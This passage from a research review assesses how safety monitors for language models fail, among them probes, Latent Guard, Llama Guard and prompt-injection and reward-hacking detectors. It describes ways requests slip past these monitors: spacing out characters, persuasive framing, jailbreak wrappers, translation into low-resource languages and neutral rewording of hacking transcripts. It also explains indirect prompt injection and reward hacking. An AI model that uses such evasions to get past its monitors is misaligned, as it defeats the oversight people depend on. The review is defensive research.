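Choosing a better threshold removes only part of the error. Schwarz averaged the share of harmful requests missed and the share of harmless requests flagged, a measure on which guessing scores 0.5. At the original thresholds, this error works out at 0.37 to 0.50. Choosing the threshold on some of the matched pairs and testing it on others reduced the error to between 0.23 and 0.33. Much of the original failure therefore came from threshold shift, and the rest is ranking loss. Three of the five probes met all of the criteria Schwarz had set in advance for an "entanglement wall": strong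 ranking on broad data, a large loss on matched pairs, and errors that persist after recalibration. The other two gave mixed results.

Other ways of fitting the probe changed which mistakes it made. Schwarz trained logistic regressions, support vector machines and small neural networks on the same activations of the same 200 requests. These classifiers flagged at most 21% of the harmless requests, but they caught only 20 to 67% of the harmful ones. Logistic regression improved the ranking, with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.89.

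The two requests in a pair may not always match closely. Schwarz had a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, judge the pairs without seeing the labels or scores. It agreed with 94% of the labels and found the same topic in 93% of its comparisons, but the same form of request in only 72%. Removing the requests with disputed labels barely changed the results. The differences in form remain a concern, because a classifier could learn to separate the requests by form.

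### Spaces and underscores

Schwarz also altered the spelling of 151 pairs from two of the other collections, to test whether the probe on Qwen 2.5 32B would fail on requests that the language model could still judge. One alteration put a space between all adjacent characters, and another put an underscore after every letter. A milder control spaced out the letters of common function words only. Schwarz gave the model both requests in each pair and asked it to choose the more harmful one, once in each order.

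| Version | Model's choices correct | Probe's AUROC | Harmful requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 97.7% | 0.824 | 94.7% |
| Spaces between characters | 98.3% | 0.732 | 58.3% |
| Underscores after letters | 97.7% | 0.721 | 61.6% |
| Function words spaced out | 99.7% | 0.821 | 96.7% |

The threshold was set using the unaltered harmful requests, so it fits the first row by design. Schwarz then looked only at pairs that the model had judged correctly in both orders, before and after the change, and whose harmful request the probe had originally flagged. Among these pairs, the harmful request fell below the threshold in 50 of 135 (37%) with spaces, 45 of 135 (33%) with underscores, and 1 of 138 with the control.

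The comparison between the monitor and the model is unfair because the probe read only the first 64 tokens of a request, while the model saw the whole text. Both heavy alterations pushed every request past that limit. If each spaced letter takes one token, 64 tokens cover about a dozen English words. After each heavy alteration, 12 pairs had exactly tied scores, compared with none before, as expected if both requests in a pair open with the same words and the probe never reaches the point where they differ. The cutoff may therefore explain some of what looks like the dangerous kind of failure, where the monitor misses a text that the model still understands. Rerunning the probe on the full requests would show how much of the loss comes from the spelling.

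The result also depends on pooling. Averaging over tokens gave about the same result as taking the highest values, but reading only the last token made the damage worse by Schwarz's criteria. This particular disguise would be easy to counter by removing the spaces and underscores before the text reaches the probe.

### Training on matched examples

If a monitor fails because its training data let it rely on the wrong cue, the obvious remedy is to add examples in which that cue is misleading. The bribery monitor from the first section has the score αt + βm − 2, where t marks the word "bribe" and m the concept, and its original training data require only that α + β = 4. The sentence about the spelling test is a hard negative, meaning a harmless text that resembles the harmful ones. It contains the word without the concept, so it scores α − 2. If it is added to the training data, α must be below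 2 for it to pass, so β must be above 2. A message about a "kickback", which scores β − 2, then raises the alarm. Adding this kind of harmless example therefore corrects both the false alarm on "bribe" and the missed detection of "kickback".

A similar correction worked for probes meant to distinguish test prompts from real use. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) found that an ordinary probe responded to format, flagging real-use prompts laid out like a benchmark and missing casually worded tests. When format and context varied separately in the training data, the probe learned to distinguish tests from real use at every layer examined.

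Schwarz trained new classifiers on the matched pairs for three of the models and tested them on pairs left out of training. The AUROC rose to between 0.980 and 0.995, and the average of the two error rates fell to between 0.04 and 0.11. Classifiers trained on the 70 pairs also worked on two of the other collections, with an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.98. The language models' activations therefore contain enough information to separate the requests, but the earlier probes did not use it. The new classifiers also used activations from a different position, the last token of the request, so the improvement may not come from the labels alone.

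Success on these pairs also need not depend on meaning. A text-only classifier that counted words reached an AUROC of 0.955 on the 70 pairs when trained on the same matched data. Combining text-based predictions with those from activations brought no measurable gain. The two requests in each pair share a topic, but their wording evidently differs often enough for a word counter to tell them apart, perhaps through verbs such as "analyse" and "deploy". A classifier can therefore learn the distinction from this kind of matched data, but these collections cannot establish whether it would recognise the same actions in unfamiliar words, because they all came from the same drafting and reviewing process.

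More varied training data may have some of the same effect without matched pairs. Schwarz fitted two more probes to about 3,000 requests in 43 categories, 19 of them harmless. With thresholds set on other requests from that collection, the probes caught 87 to 97% of the harmful requests in the 70 pairs and flagged 13 to 26% of the harmless ones. On the other three collections, detection ranged from 56 to 91%. These probes also used a different formula and pooling method, so it is hard to say how much the data contributed.

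Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, tested the remedy on indirect prompt injection and measured its drawbacks. In this kind of attack, an attacker plants instructions in the emails, files or web pages that an AI agent reads while it works. Developers usually train probes to detect it on recordings of attacked agents, with the moment just after the agent reads the planted text as the positive example and all other moments as negatives. The two kinds of moment differ in many ways besides the attack. A classifier that used only the position in the conversation and the length of the texts, without any activations, reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98.

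The researchers therefore added two kinds of harmless example to the training data. A "clean twin" is the same moment of the same task without the planted text. A "look-alike" contains a harmless notice in the attacker's usual formatting, such as news that a meeting has moved to Friday. They also added plain-text attacks, which lack that formatting, as further positive examples. The table shows the share of examples flagged in each test case at the default threshold, taking the median across six language models. An application is "new" if none of the training data came from it, such as a travel-booking tool for a probe trained on banking and Slack.

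| Test case | Familiar, standard training | Familiar, matched training | New, standard training | New, matched training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twin (harmless) | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| Look-alike (harmless) | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Ordinary instruction to a person (harmless) | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |
| Attack in plain text | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |

In familiar applications, the remedy removed most false alarms with almost no downside. The new classifier explains little of this improvement, because it still flagged 59% of clean twins and 95% of look-alikes when trained on the standard data. Each addition to the training data corrected a different shortcut. Adding only clean twins cut false alarms on clean twins from 57% to 22%, while adding the same number of harmless moments from elsewhere in the conversation cut them only to 45%. Adding only look-alikes cut false alarms on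 look-alikes from 96% to 12% but left many clean twins flagged.

In new applications the matched probe still raised few false alarms, but it caught only 58% of plain-text attacks. Much of this shortfall came from a threshold shift, because the probe's scores were lower overall. It ranked plain-text attacks above their clean twins better than the standard probe did, with an AUROC of 0.85 against 0.78. But when Kale and Vishwanath reset each probe's threshold to flag 1% of the new application's ordinary content, the matched probe caught 74% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, and the standard probe caught 87%. A threshold that strict is already above most clean twins' scores, so the standard probe's shortcuts cause fewer false alarms on them.

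The same training data also improved a text-only classifier, cutting its false alarm rate on look-alikes in familiar applications from 81% to 4%. The classifier separated formatted attacks from their clean counterparts at least as well as the probe did. It was weaker on plain-text attacks, catching 85% in familiar applications and none in new ones at the default threshold. The activations therefore gave the probe an advantage when the attacker's usual wording was missing.

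Training on matched examples mainly corrects the shortcuts those examples were written to target. The harmless look-alikes in Kale and Vishwanath's training data all had the same formatting, a block marked as important information. In familiar applications, the probe flagged 11% of harmless notices with that formatting, but 49% of those with other openings that attackers use, such as "TODO:". Without matched training, it flagged 92%, so the benefit partly carried over to the new openings. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) found less carryover in detectors that read only text. Retraining them with 419 harmless prompts full of security vocabulary cleared up false alarms on other prompts written to a similar pattern, but not on 872 harmless prompts from outside sources. Varying the number of added prompts between 100 and 419 did not solve the problem, which suggests that a developer gains more from a new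 source of hard negatives than from more of the same kind.

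## Synonyms, slang and persuasive framing

Rewording a request is the opposite of the matched-pair test, which uses different requests that share the same words. Mishra and colleagues tested 38 activation monitors on 2,248 reworded requests, using 15 open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. The monitors differed in method, read position and training data. The study focused on Latent Guard, whose inventors had reported that it caught persuasively worded requests that a dedicated safety classifier missed.

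### How Latent Guard works

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that harmful requests had similar activations at the end of the user's instruction whether or not the model went on to refuse them, but that just before the reply, the activations grouped by whether the model refused. A monitor that reads activations at the end of the instruction might therefore recognise a harmful request even when the model is about to comply.

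Latent Guard reads that first position. From 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples, it computes the average activation of each class at every layer, μ⁺ and μ⁻. The score of a new request with activation h is

score = average over all layers of [cos(h, μ⁺) − cos(h, μ⁻)]

where cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. A positive score means the request is closer to the harmful average, and the monitor flags it.

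Zhao and colleagues tested Latent Guard on persuasive prompts that had got three models to comply. It caught 42%, 65% and 75% of the prompts for the three models, while Llama Guard 3, a language model that Meta trained to classify unsafe text, caught 0%, 7% and 18%. Persuasion sometimes lowered Latent Guard's score so far that a harmful request looked harmless. Each detector used its own fixed threshold, so these figures don't show which one is better at ranking requests by harmfulness.

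### The reworded requests

Most of the rewordings come from *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024), a collection of 440 harmful requests, all phrased as commands, with 20 altered versions of each. Mishra and colleagues used some of these and added two other kinds of prompt. Every prompt has the same label as its original.

| Component | Label | Prompts | Change | Refused by a typical model |
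|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface rewording | harmful | 662 | question form, slang, technical terms, dialect or misspellings | 65% |
| Persuasive framing | harmful | 750 | an argument that makes the request sound legitimate | 5% |
| Jailbreak, harmful | harmful | 300 | an elaborate wrapper around the request | 24% |
| Jailbreak, harmless | harmless | 300 | the same kind of wrapper around a harmless request | 4% |
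| Alarming but harmless | harmless | 236 | one or two words made to sound violent or criminal | 4% |

One persuasive prompt asks how people fabricate invoices, on the grounds that preventing fraud requires knowing this. One alarming prompt asks for a three-step plan to "assassinate procrastination". Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote the alarming prompts and Claude Opus 5.5 checked them. The researchers read only ten pairs themselves and found about two of them weak.

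The last column shows how much more persuasion affects a model than slang does. Xie and colleagues had found the same pattern in older models. In their tests, GPT-4o answered 30% of the plain requests, 42% of those in slang and 82 to 95% of those with a persuasive argument.

Persuasive framing is a borderline case of a surface change, because the added argument gives the request a new stated purpose. An explanation of fraud techniques for a supposed investigator may also differ from instructions for a fraudster. The label carried over from the original request is therefore less certain than it is for slang.

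### Near-perfect scores that did not last

The table compares detectors on held-out prompts from familiar sources and on the reworded set, using the median across the 15 models. All the activation monitors read activations at the last token of the instruction. All detectors except Llama Guard 3 and the one in the first row were trained on the same 2,000 harmful and 2,000 harmless prompts.

| Detector | AUROC, familiar | AUROC, reworded | Harmful caught |
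|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Guard as published (200 examples) | at least 0.998 | 0.62 | 22.5% |
| Latent Guard | at least 0.998 | 0.65 | 24.1% |
| Linear probe | at least 0.998 | 0.809 | 31.5% |
| Small neural network on activations | at least 0.998 | 0.809 | 36.0% |
| Word counts | 0.96–0.98 | 0.75 | 23.9% |
| Sentence embedding, linear | 0.98–0.99 | 0.794 | 32.7% |
| Sentence embedding, small neural network | 0.98–0.99 | 0.811 | 34.9% |
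| Llama Guard 3 | 1.000 | 0.811 | 39.5% |

All three classifiers are text-only baselines. The word-count classifier uses single words and pairs of adjacent words, with extra weight on rare ones. The two sentence-embedding classifiers use a small, separate language model that turns a text into one vector.

Word counts beat the published Latent Guard in every model. The word counter had 20 times as much training data, which makes the comparison slightly unfair, but Latent Guard improved only to 0.65 with the same data. The linear probe clearly beat word counts, by 0.06 in AUROC. Its lead over the linear classifier on sentence embeddings was only 0.015. That difference was statistically clear in only four models, and in one of those four the embeddings did better. On this mix of prompts, a large model's activations were about as useful as a small text encoder's embeddings. Monitors that pool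 over many tokens might do better, but Mishra and colleagues did not test any.

The last column compares each detector with the model's own refusals. A typical model refused 4.5% of the harmless reworded prompts and 32.1% of the harmful ones. For each model, the researchers set every detector's threshold to flag as many harmless prompts as the model refused, then counted the harmful prompts each detector caught. For 13 models, Latent Guard caught fewer harmful prompts than the model refused, and it did not catch more for any model. The linear probe caught about as many as the models refused.

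The results depend heavily on which harmless prompts are used to set the threshold. With a threshold based on ordinary harmless prompts, the linear probe flagged 72% of the persuasive harmful requests that the models had answered, but it also flagged 35% of the harmless reworded prompts.

### What each kind of rewording costs

An AUROC of 0.62 on the whole set mixes several effects. To isolate one, Mishra and colleagues defined the "rewording drop":

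drop = AUROC(original requests) − AUROC(reworded requests)

Both terms compare the requests with the same familiar prompts of the opposite class. If the drop is 0, the rewording has cost nothing.

For Latent Guard, surface rewording (question form, slang, technical terms, dialect and misspellings) caused an average drop of 0.08 with 100 training examples per class and 0.02 with 2,000. Rewording therefore explains little of the fall from 0.998 to 0.62, although one of the five kinds could have caused a larger loss than the average. Much of the fall must come from the other components, including the harmless prompts that look harmful.

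Persuasive framing lowered Latent Guard's score by 0.10 to 0.37, depending on the model, and more training data did not eliminate the drop in any of the 15 models. The linear probe trained on 2,000 examples per class had no such drop. Its AUROC on persuasive requests was 0.11 higher than the linear embedding classifier's, with a clear advantage in every model.

The two monitors use extra data differently. Latent Guard compares a request with the average of the harmful examples and the average of the harmless ones, and more examples only make those averages more precise. If the two sets differ in vocabulary as well as intent, the averages will still reflect both differences. A probe can learn to put less weight on misleading cues. With 2,000 examples per class, the probe's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.32 to the difference between the averages. Using the difference between the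 averages at one selected layer, instead of averaging over all layers, raised AUROC from 0.65 to 0.74, and learning the weights raised it to 0.81.

It is less clear whether the probe recognises the harmful request behind the argument. The rewording set contains no harmless requests with persuasive framing, and the rewording drop compares persuasive harmful requests with plain harmless ones. A probe that treated a long justification as evidence of harm would therefore show no drop either. This probe may do so to some extent. When Mishra and colleagues set the threshold using only the alarming prompts, it flagged 59% of the harmless requests in jailbreak wrappers, whereas the models refused 4% of the harmless requests in those wrappers. Its training data included many harmless requests with alarming words, so it had learned not to flag those, but it apparently still treated elaborate wrappers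 as evidence of harm. Adding the same persuasive arguments to harmless requests would show whether the probe detects the request or the framing. The training data may also have contained some persuasive wording, since the researchers kept each request and its rewrites on the same side of the split but did not exclude whole styles.

The jailbreak prompts do include harmless counterparts, and Latent Guard did badly on the combined set. At its published threshold on Gemma-3-12B, it missed only 11% of the harmful requests but flagged 79% of the harmless ones. On Qwen3-32B, it flagged only 3% of the harmless requests but missed 80% of the harmful ones. In every model, the two error rates added up to between 78% and 96%, where random flagging would give 100%. Testing only harmful prompts would have made Latent Guard look excellent on Gemma and useless on Qwen.

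Llama Guard 3 failed differently. It still ranked reworded requests well, with a rewording drop of at most 0.03 for any component. But when a persuasive argument was added to requests it had flagged in plain wording, it flagged only 11% of them. This threshold shift explains why Llama Guard 3 looked so weak beside Latent Guard in the comparison by Zhao and colleagues. At the same false-alarm rate, it caught 17 percentage points more of the harmful reworded prompts than the published Latent Guard.

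Jev, a commercial classifier from TypeSafe, did better using text alone, with an AUROC of 0.90 on the reworded set, and caught 67% of the harmful prompts. But when the requests it had caught in plain wording were rewritten to be persuasive, it missed 46% of them.

### Reading just before the reply

Moving Latent Guard from the end of the instruction to the last token before the reply, with the same formula and the same 200 examples, raised its AUROC on the reworded set from 0.62 to 0.78 and the share of harmful prompts caught from 22.5% to 43.9%. At the new position, it beat the model's own refusals in 12 of the 15 models and did worse in none, with a median gain of 7 percentage points.

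The model computes the first word of its reply from the activations at this position, so they must contain its decision on whether to refuse. They can also show how close the decision was, so a monitor can give different scores to a model that nearly refused and one that was far from refusing, even if both answer. Mishra and colleagues argue that this explains the improvement, and that the monitor's score reflects the decision more than the harmfulness of the request.

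Their main evidence is a test that compares models with each other. Take two models, A and B, and keep only the requests that exactly one of them refused. Let π_A be the AUROC of A's monitor at predicting A's refusals on these requests, and π_B the same for B. The test computes

Π = π_A + π_B − 1

If the monitors score only the request, they rank requests the same way in both models. Suppose that ranking puts requests A refused above those B refused 70% of the time. Then π_A is 0.7, π_B is 0.3 and Π is 0. If each monitor instead follows its own model's decision, π_A and π_B can both be 0.7, which makes Π 0.4.

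On the reworded set, the published Latent Guard had a Π of 0.05 at the end of the instruction and 0.42 just before the reply. For comparison, the model's probability of starting its reply with a typical refusal word had a Π of 0.49. A tendency to refuse that all the models share would also give a Π of 0, so the test can't detect it. The test can show that a score depends on the particular model, and Latent Guard's score just before the reply clearly does.

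Other results also suggest that the position just before the reply mainly holds the model's decision to refuse, not a judgement of harm. Four monitors built specifically to predict refusal caught 40 to 45% of the harmful prompts, about as many as Latent Guard at the same position. Adding harm labels made a linear probe at this position worse. With 100 examples per class, it beat the model's refusals by 8 points, but with 2,000 it was 2.5 points below them, and its Π fell from 0.25 to 0.12. More labels should have helped if the position mainly held a judgement of harm. The dependence on the decision and the advantage over refusals both appeared about 40 to 50% of the way through the layers.

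The difference also appears in individual prompts, such as a harmless one that asks for synonyms of "happy" that the user can "murder" in an essay. Llama-3-8B answered it, and Latent Guard raised a false alarm only at the end of the instruction. Gemma-3-12B refused it, and Latent Guard raised a false alarm only at the point just before the reply.

Part of the gain comes from measurement error. Mishra and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if it contained one of a list of phrases. A monitor can improve on the model's own refusals only by flagging harmful requests that the model answered, and this one flagged about 18% of them. But when another language model examined 135 replies to harmful prompts that had been counted as answers, it found that only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or softened answers, or refusals in other words. The gain therefore probably includes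 many refusals that weren't on the phrase list. The 135 replies were only a sample, though, and a few of the flagged replies that the researchers read did comply in full.

A monitor that reads the model's decision about a request offers little protection when persuasion changes that decision. Of the 750 persuasive harmful requests, Llama-3-8B answered 366 that Latent Guard missed at both positions and that Llama Guard 3 also missed. The figure was 411 for Gemma-3-12B and 568 for Qwen3-8B.

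Blunt wording may also make the model refuse a request and the monitor flag it, even if the monitor does not read the model's decision. Mishra and colleagues think this explanation fits the end of the instruction, where the monitor's score hardly depends on that decision. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) reports that every monitor flagged more of the same requests as their wording became blunter. With the mildest wording, Latent Guard caught 66% of the requests that the model refused but only 24% of those it answered. A looser threshold that allowed 10% false alarms still missed half of the answered requests.

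### An honesty direction on paraphrased questions

Zolfaghari (2026) reports a larger failure in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*. For each of five language models, Zolfaghari trained one variant on correct answers and another on plausible but wrong answers. A linear probe learned to tell which variant had produced an activation, with an AUROC of at least 0.9997. When Zolfaghari applied the probe's learned direction to paraphrases of 106 held-out questions, AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59. The paraphrases were made by substituting words, changing sentence structure, or translating the question into another language and back.

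The paper attributes the collapse to wording, but the 106 questions were also new, and it reports no score for them in their original form. The test therefore cannot separate the effect of new wording from the effect of new questions. New questions alone are an unlikely cause, because keeping all examples of a question on one side of the split lowered AUROC by at most 0.019 in the main experiment, and the probes scored 0.91 to 1.00 on a different collection of questions.

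However, the model variants in the paraphrase test may also have differed from those in the main experiment, because Zolfaghari had lost the original computing environment. Zolfaghari found that a probe could tell apart two variants trained on random data unrelated to honesty (AUROC 0.99 to 1.00), so any fine-tuning leaves a recognisable trace. A direction that partly reflects the trace of one pair of variants might therefore fail on another pair, even if the wording stayed the same.

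The drop in scores may have a cause other than wording. Within each model, scores for the three kinds of paraphrase differed by less than 0.02. If wording were the main problem, replacing a few words should have lowered scores less than restructuring the question, because it changes the question less. Scoring the original 106 questions on the same variants would show how much of the drop the paraphrases caused. Even a clear result would apply only to a probe that tells two trained variants apart, which is a different task from detecting when one model is being dishonest.

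### Reworded transcripts of reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting credit for a task by exploiting the way it is checked, for example by reading the expected output from the test files. Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, trained a reward hacking detector on transcripts of AI agents working at a command line. A separate text encoder with 14 million parameters turns each transcript into a vector, and a linear probe classifies the vector. The detector's AUROC on unfamiliar tasks was 0.95, but it doesn't use the agent's own activations, so this is evidence about a text classifier rather than an activation-based monitor.

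The researchers took 30 hacking transcripts that the probe had caught and had Claude Haiku rewrite the agent's reasoning in neutral technical language. The commands stayed the same. The probe still caught 23 of the 30 (77%, with a 95% Wilson confidence interval of about 59 to 88%). The average score fell from 0.89 to 0.62.

The sample is so small that the true loss could be one detection in eight or two in five. The test also included only transcripts the probe had already caught, so rewording could only lower the number of detections. It did not check whether rewording innocent transcripts causes false alarms.

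AUROC fell to 0.62 when Belenky and colleagues removed the reasoning altogether, so the unchanged commands probably do not explain most of the probe's performance. Some cue in the reasoning apparently survived the rewriting, and it may have been either the description of the hack or the style. According to the dataset's documentation, a language model had already rewritten the reasoning in the hacking transcripts to remove explicit references to hacking. There is no mention of similar rewriting for the other transcripts. The probe may therefore have learned partly to recognise rewritten text, and a second rewrite would not necessarily remove that cue.

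Keeping the commands fixed was sensible, because paraphrasing a prompt can change what a model does. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) trained monitors to predict whether a user's hint had changed a model's answer to a moral question. Monitors given the original conversation had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, while those given a light paraphrase had 0.87 to 0.91. The monitors in the second group were also trained on paraphrases, so unfamiliar wording can't explain the gap. For some questions, the model's answer without the hint differed between the two phrasings, so the correct label differed as well. Researchers who test a behaviour monitor on reworded prompts therefore have to run the model again and label its new responses.

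## Translated requests

Translation replaces almost every word of a request. Models also refuse far fewer harmful requests in languages with little text on the web. Aziz and colleagues argue that the models still register these requests as harmful, but with scores too low to trigger a refusal. They see this as a threshold shift, which a new threshold for each language would fix. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, instead see ranking loss. They argue that the distinction between harmful and harmless requests breaks down, and that easy test data had concealed this.

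### Fewer refusals, but separable scores

Aziz and colleagues grouped 23 languages by their share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Ten high-resource languages, including English, French and Chinese, each make up more than 1% of it. Six low-resource languages (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba) each make up less than 0.1%. The harmful requests came from AdvBench and two similar collections, and the harmless ones from Alpaca. Google Translate produced the versions in other languages.

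Averaged over Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, the refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 87.9% in the high-resource languages to 43.9% in the low-resource ones. The models differed widely. In Swahili, Gemma refused 86.2% of harmful requests and Qwen only 22.9%. In Amharic, Qwen refused 4.4% of harmful requests and 5.4% of harmless ones, so its refusals no longer depended on whether a request was harmful.

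To test whether the activations still distinguished the two classes, the researchers pooled activations from the ten high-resource languages and subtracted the average for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. They scored requests in the other languages by their component along the resulting direction. AUROC was above 0.85 in most languages and far above chance in all of them. Because the harmful requests' scores dropped but mostly stayed above those of harmless requests, the researchers blame the threshold.

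A missing refusal does not always mean that the model gave harmful help. Aziz and colleagues told their judge, GPT-4o-mini, to count garbled or irrelevant replies as non-refusals. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) counted unsafe answers instead, and found that Llama-3.1-8B gave them to 35 of 375 prompts (9%) in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog, and to none of 75 prompts in English. Aziz and colleagues found that the same model failed to refuse 61% of harmful requests in Swahili and 79% in Yoruba. The prompts and judges differed, but the gap suggests that many unrefused requests got a useless reply.

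### The same test with hard negatives

Balani and Panda trained two English probes on each of two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Aya-Expanse-8B. The "easy" probe learned to separate AdvBench's requests for help with crimes from Alpaca's everyday instructions. Because those are easy to tell apart, they also trained a "hard" probe to separate XSTest's harmful and harmless prompts, which share alarming words. The easy and hard datasets each had 200 harmful and 250 harmless prompts. Prompt length alone separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.69 on the easy data and 0.53 on the hard data.

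A small version of NLLB-200, Meta's translation model, translated all the prompts into nine languages. The probes then scored the translations without training in those languages. The table shows the probes' AUROC next to Qwen's refusal rates from Aziz and colleagues, who did not test Vietnamese or Telugu. The last column is a measure of translation quality, explained below.

| Language | Harmful requests Qwen refused | Qwen, easy | Qwen, hard | Aya, easy | Aya, hard | Translation score |
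|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 89.5% | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 100 |
| French | 85.1% | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.989 | 0.995 | 72.8 |
| Spanish | 85.7% | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.999 | 0.992 | 76.6 |
| Mandarin | 81.3% | 0.999 | 0.964 | 0.997 | 0.974 | 62.4 |
| Vietnamese | | 1.000 | 0.981 | 1.000 | 0.990 | 67.6 |
| Arabic | 82.5% | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.994 | 0.965 | 67.7 |
| Hindi | 66.3% | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.999 | 0.980 | 72.0 |
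| Telugu | | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.977 | 0.804 | 68.6 |
| Swahili | 22.9% | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.983 | 0.767 | 61.9 |
| Amharic | 4.4% | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.912 | 0.547 | 55.5 |

On the easy data, the probes ranked requests well even in Amharic, which agrees with Aziz and colleagues' results. On the hard data, their ranking was still good in French and Spanish, but much worse in Telugu and Swahili, and close to chance in Amharic.

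The two papers' results are compatible if translation preserves a request's topic better than its details. A monitor can separate a request about weapons from one about recipes with only a weak signal of the topic, but it needs the details to tell "kill a person" from "kill a Python process", and those may be lost in Amharic.

*OMNIGUARD* (Verma, Hines and colleagues, 2025) supports the same conclusion. The researchers trained a small neural network on activations of Llama-3.3-70B, using prompts in about half of 73 languages. The 73 included 20 ciphers, such as base64. Accuracy averaged 82% on the remaining languages. The classifier could be fairly accurate even in languages where Llama was near chance at judging whether a sentence was positive or negative, which suggests that it did not need a full understanding of the request. The 82% is partly due to easy test data, since five of the seven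 test sets appear to contain only harmful prompts. Accuracy was 71 to 73% on the two sets that mixed harmful and harmless prompts.

Aziz and colleagues found a similar weakness when they tested their classifiers on harmful requests written or edited by native speakers of Indonesian and related languages. Most of the errors involved privacy leaks, misleading information and overreliance on chatbots, where the harm is less obvious from the wording than in requests about weapons.

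### What else changed between the easy and hard tests

Balani and Panda trained a new probe for the hard prompts instead of reusing the easy probe, and for each probe they chose the layer that worked best in English. On Qwen, that was layer 13 of 28 for the easy probe and layer 23 for the hard probe. The drop in AUROC therefore combines the effects of harder prompts, different training data and a later layer.

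A late layer may transfer poorly between languages because the model's processing there is already specific to the output language. Verma and colleagues compared how similar the activations were for translations of the same sentence and for unrelated sentences, and chose layer 57 of about 80, where the difference was largest. On four toxicity datasets, a classifier at that layer averaged 73% accuracy, compared with 68% at layer 75 and 59% at the last layer. However, Aya's hard probe read layer 20 of 32 and lost almost as much accuracy as Qwen's, so depth is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Scores for both probes at every layer would show how much of the loss depth explains.

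The token position a probe reads may also matter. Balani and Panda added the chat format with an empty reply and read activations at the last token, apparently just before the model starts to answer. Mishra and colleagues found that activations there largely reflect whether the model will refuse. Since Qwen rarely refuses harmful requests in Swahili or Amharic, a probe at this position could fail even if activations earlier in the prompt encoded the harm.

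Balani and Panda also did not train a probe within any of the nine languages, so their results cannot distinguish two explanations for the collapse in Amharic. The activations may not separate the prompts at all, or they may separate them along a different direction from the English one. Rahbar (2026), in *The Score Is Not the Structure*, shows why this check matters. Rahbar trained probes to recognise correct verb agreement in 17 languages and applied each probe to the other 16. Accuracy fell with linguistic distance (correlation −0.66). But in Hindi, Urdu, Turkish and Arabic, the probe was no better than guessing even in the language it was trained on. Without those four languages, the correlation weakened to −0.47. Part of that change may come from the narrower range of distances, because the four were among the five most distant languages.

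### Translation quality and tokens per word

A probe could also fail because the translations are bad. Balani and Panda translated each prompt back into English with the same model and compared the result with the original using chrF, a score from 0 to 100 for overlapping sequences of characters. Arabic, Vietnamese and Telugu all scored about 68, yet on Qwen the drop from easy to hard data was 0.04 in Arabic, 0.02 in Vietnamese and 0.21 in Telugu. Lower chrF scores went with larger drops overall, but this correlation was no longer significant without Amharic.

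Back-translation scores can miss the errors that matter most for XSTest. Suppose the translator renders "kill a Python process" with a verb used only for killing animals. The harmless prompt may now seem to be about a snake, but translating it back could still produce "kill" and "Python" and score high. XSTest is more prone to such errors than AdvBench because it relies on words with several meanings. Native speakers would have to check whether each prompt's label is still correct after translation.

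Balani and Panda also measured tokenizer fertility, the average number of tokens per word, by dividing the number of tokens in each translation by the number of words in the English original. For Qwen, fertility ranged from 1.07 in Mandarin to 8.19 in Telugu. When a tokenizer splits words this finely, the model has to combine more pieces before it can interpret the request, and the information may be weaker by the time it reaches the last token.

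Fertility correlated with the drop in AUROC at 0.59 on Qwen and 0.72 on Aya. But fertility tends to be high in low-resource languages, because developers build a tokenizer's vocabulary from text in which those languages are rare. To separate the two factors, Balani and Panda used partial correlations, which measure how closely two quantities are related after removing the part of each that other quantities predict.

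| Relation to the drop in AUROC | Held constant | Qwen | Aya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource level | Translation score | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Resource level | Translation score and fertility | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| Fertility | Translation score and resource level | 0.56 | 0.55 |

With nine languages and two factors held constant, a partial correlation has to exceed about 0.75 to be significant at the 5% level. None of the values in the last two rows comes close, so we can't tell from these data whether fertility, resource level or both cause the collapse. The correlations in the first row are also less significant than reported. Balani and Panda give p-values of 0.038 for Qwen and 0.032 for Aya, but these correspond to seven degrees of freedom, and only six remain after controlling for one factor. The corrected values are about 0.056 and 0.049.

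More prompts would not solve this problem, because the limit is the number of languages. One test in Rahbar's study examined whether a direction learned in one language has less effect on languages that differ more from it. The p-value was 0.0006 when the analysis treated all 272 ordered pairs of languages as independent, but 0.155 when it treated the 17 languages as the units.

Qwen's tokenizer uses about as many tokens per word in Hindi (5.3) as in Amharic (5.2), but the drop was 0.07 in Hindi and 0.42 in Amharic. The number of tokens per word therefore cannot explain the collapse on its own. A more direct test would split the same French prompts into progressively smaller tokens, raising that number without changing the language. This would still not match Telugu perfectly, because the model learned Telugu from finely split text and has rarely seen French in that form.

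### Prompts the probe has already seen in English

Balani and Panda trained each probe on all 450 English prompts and then tested it on translations of the same prompts. An activation in Qwen contains 3,584 numbers, so a probe trained on only 450 examples can fit peculiarities of individual prompts. If the French translation of a prompt produces an activation close to the English one, the probe can classify it correctly because it has already learned that prompt's label. The AUROC of 0.993 in French may therefore partly reflect memorized prompts.

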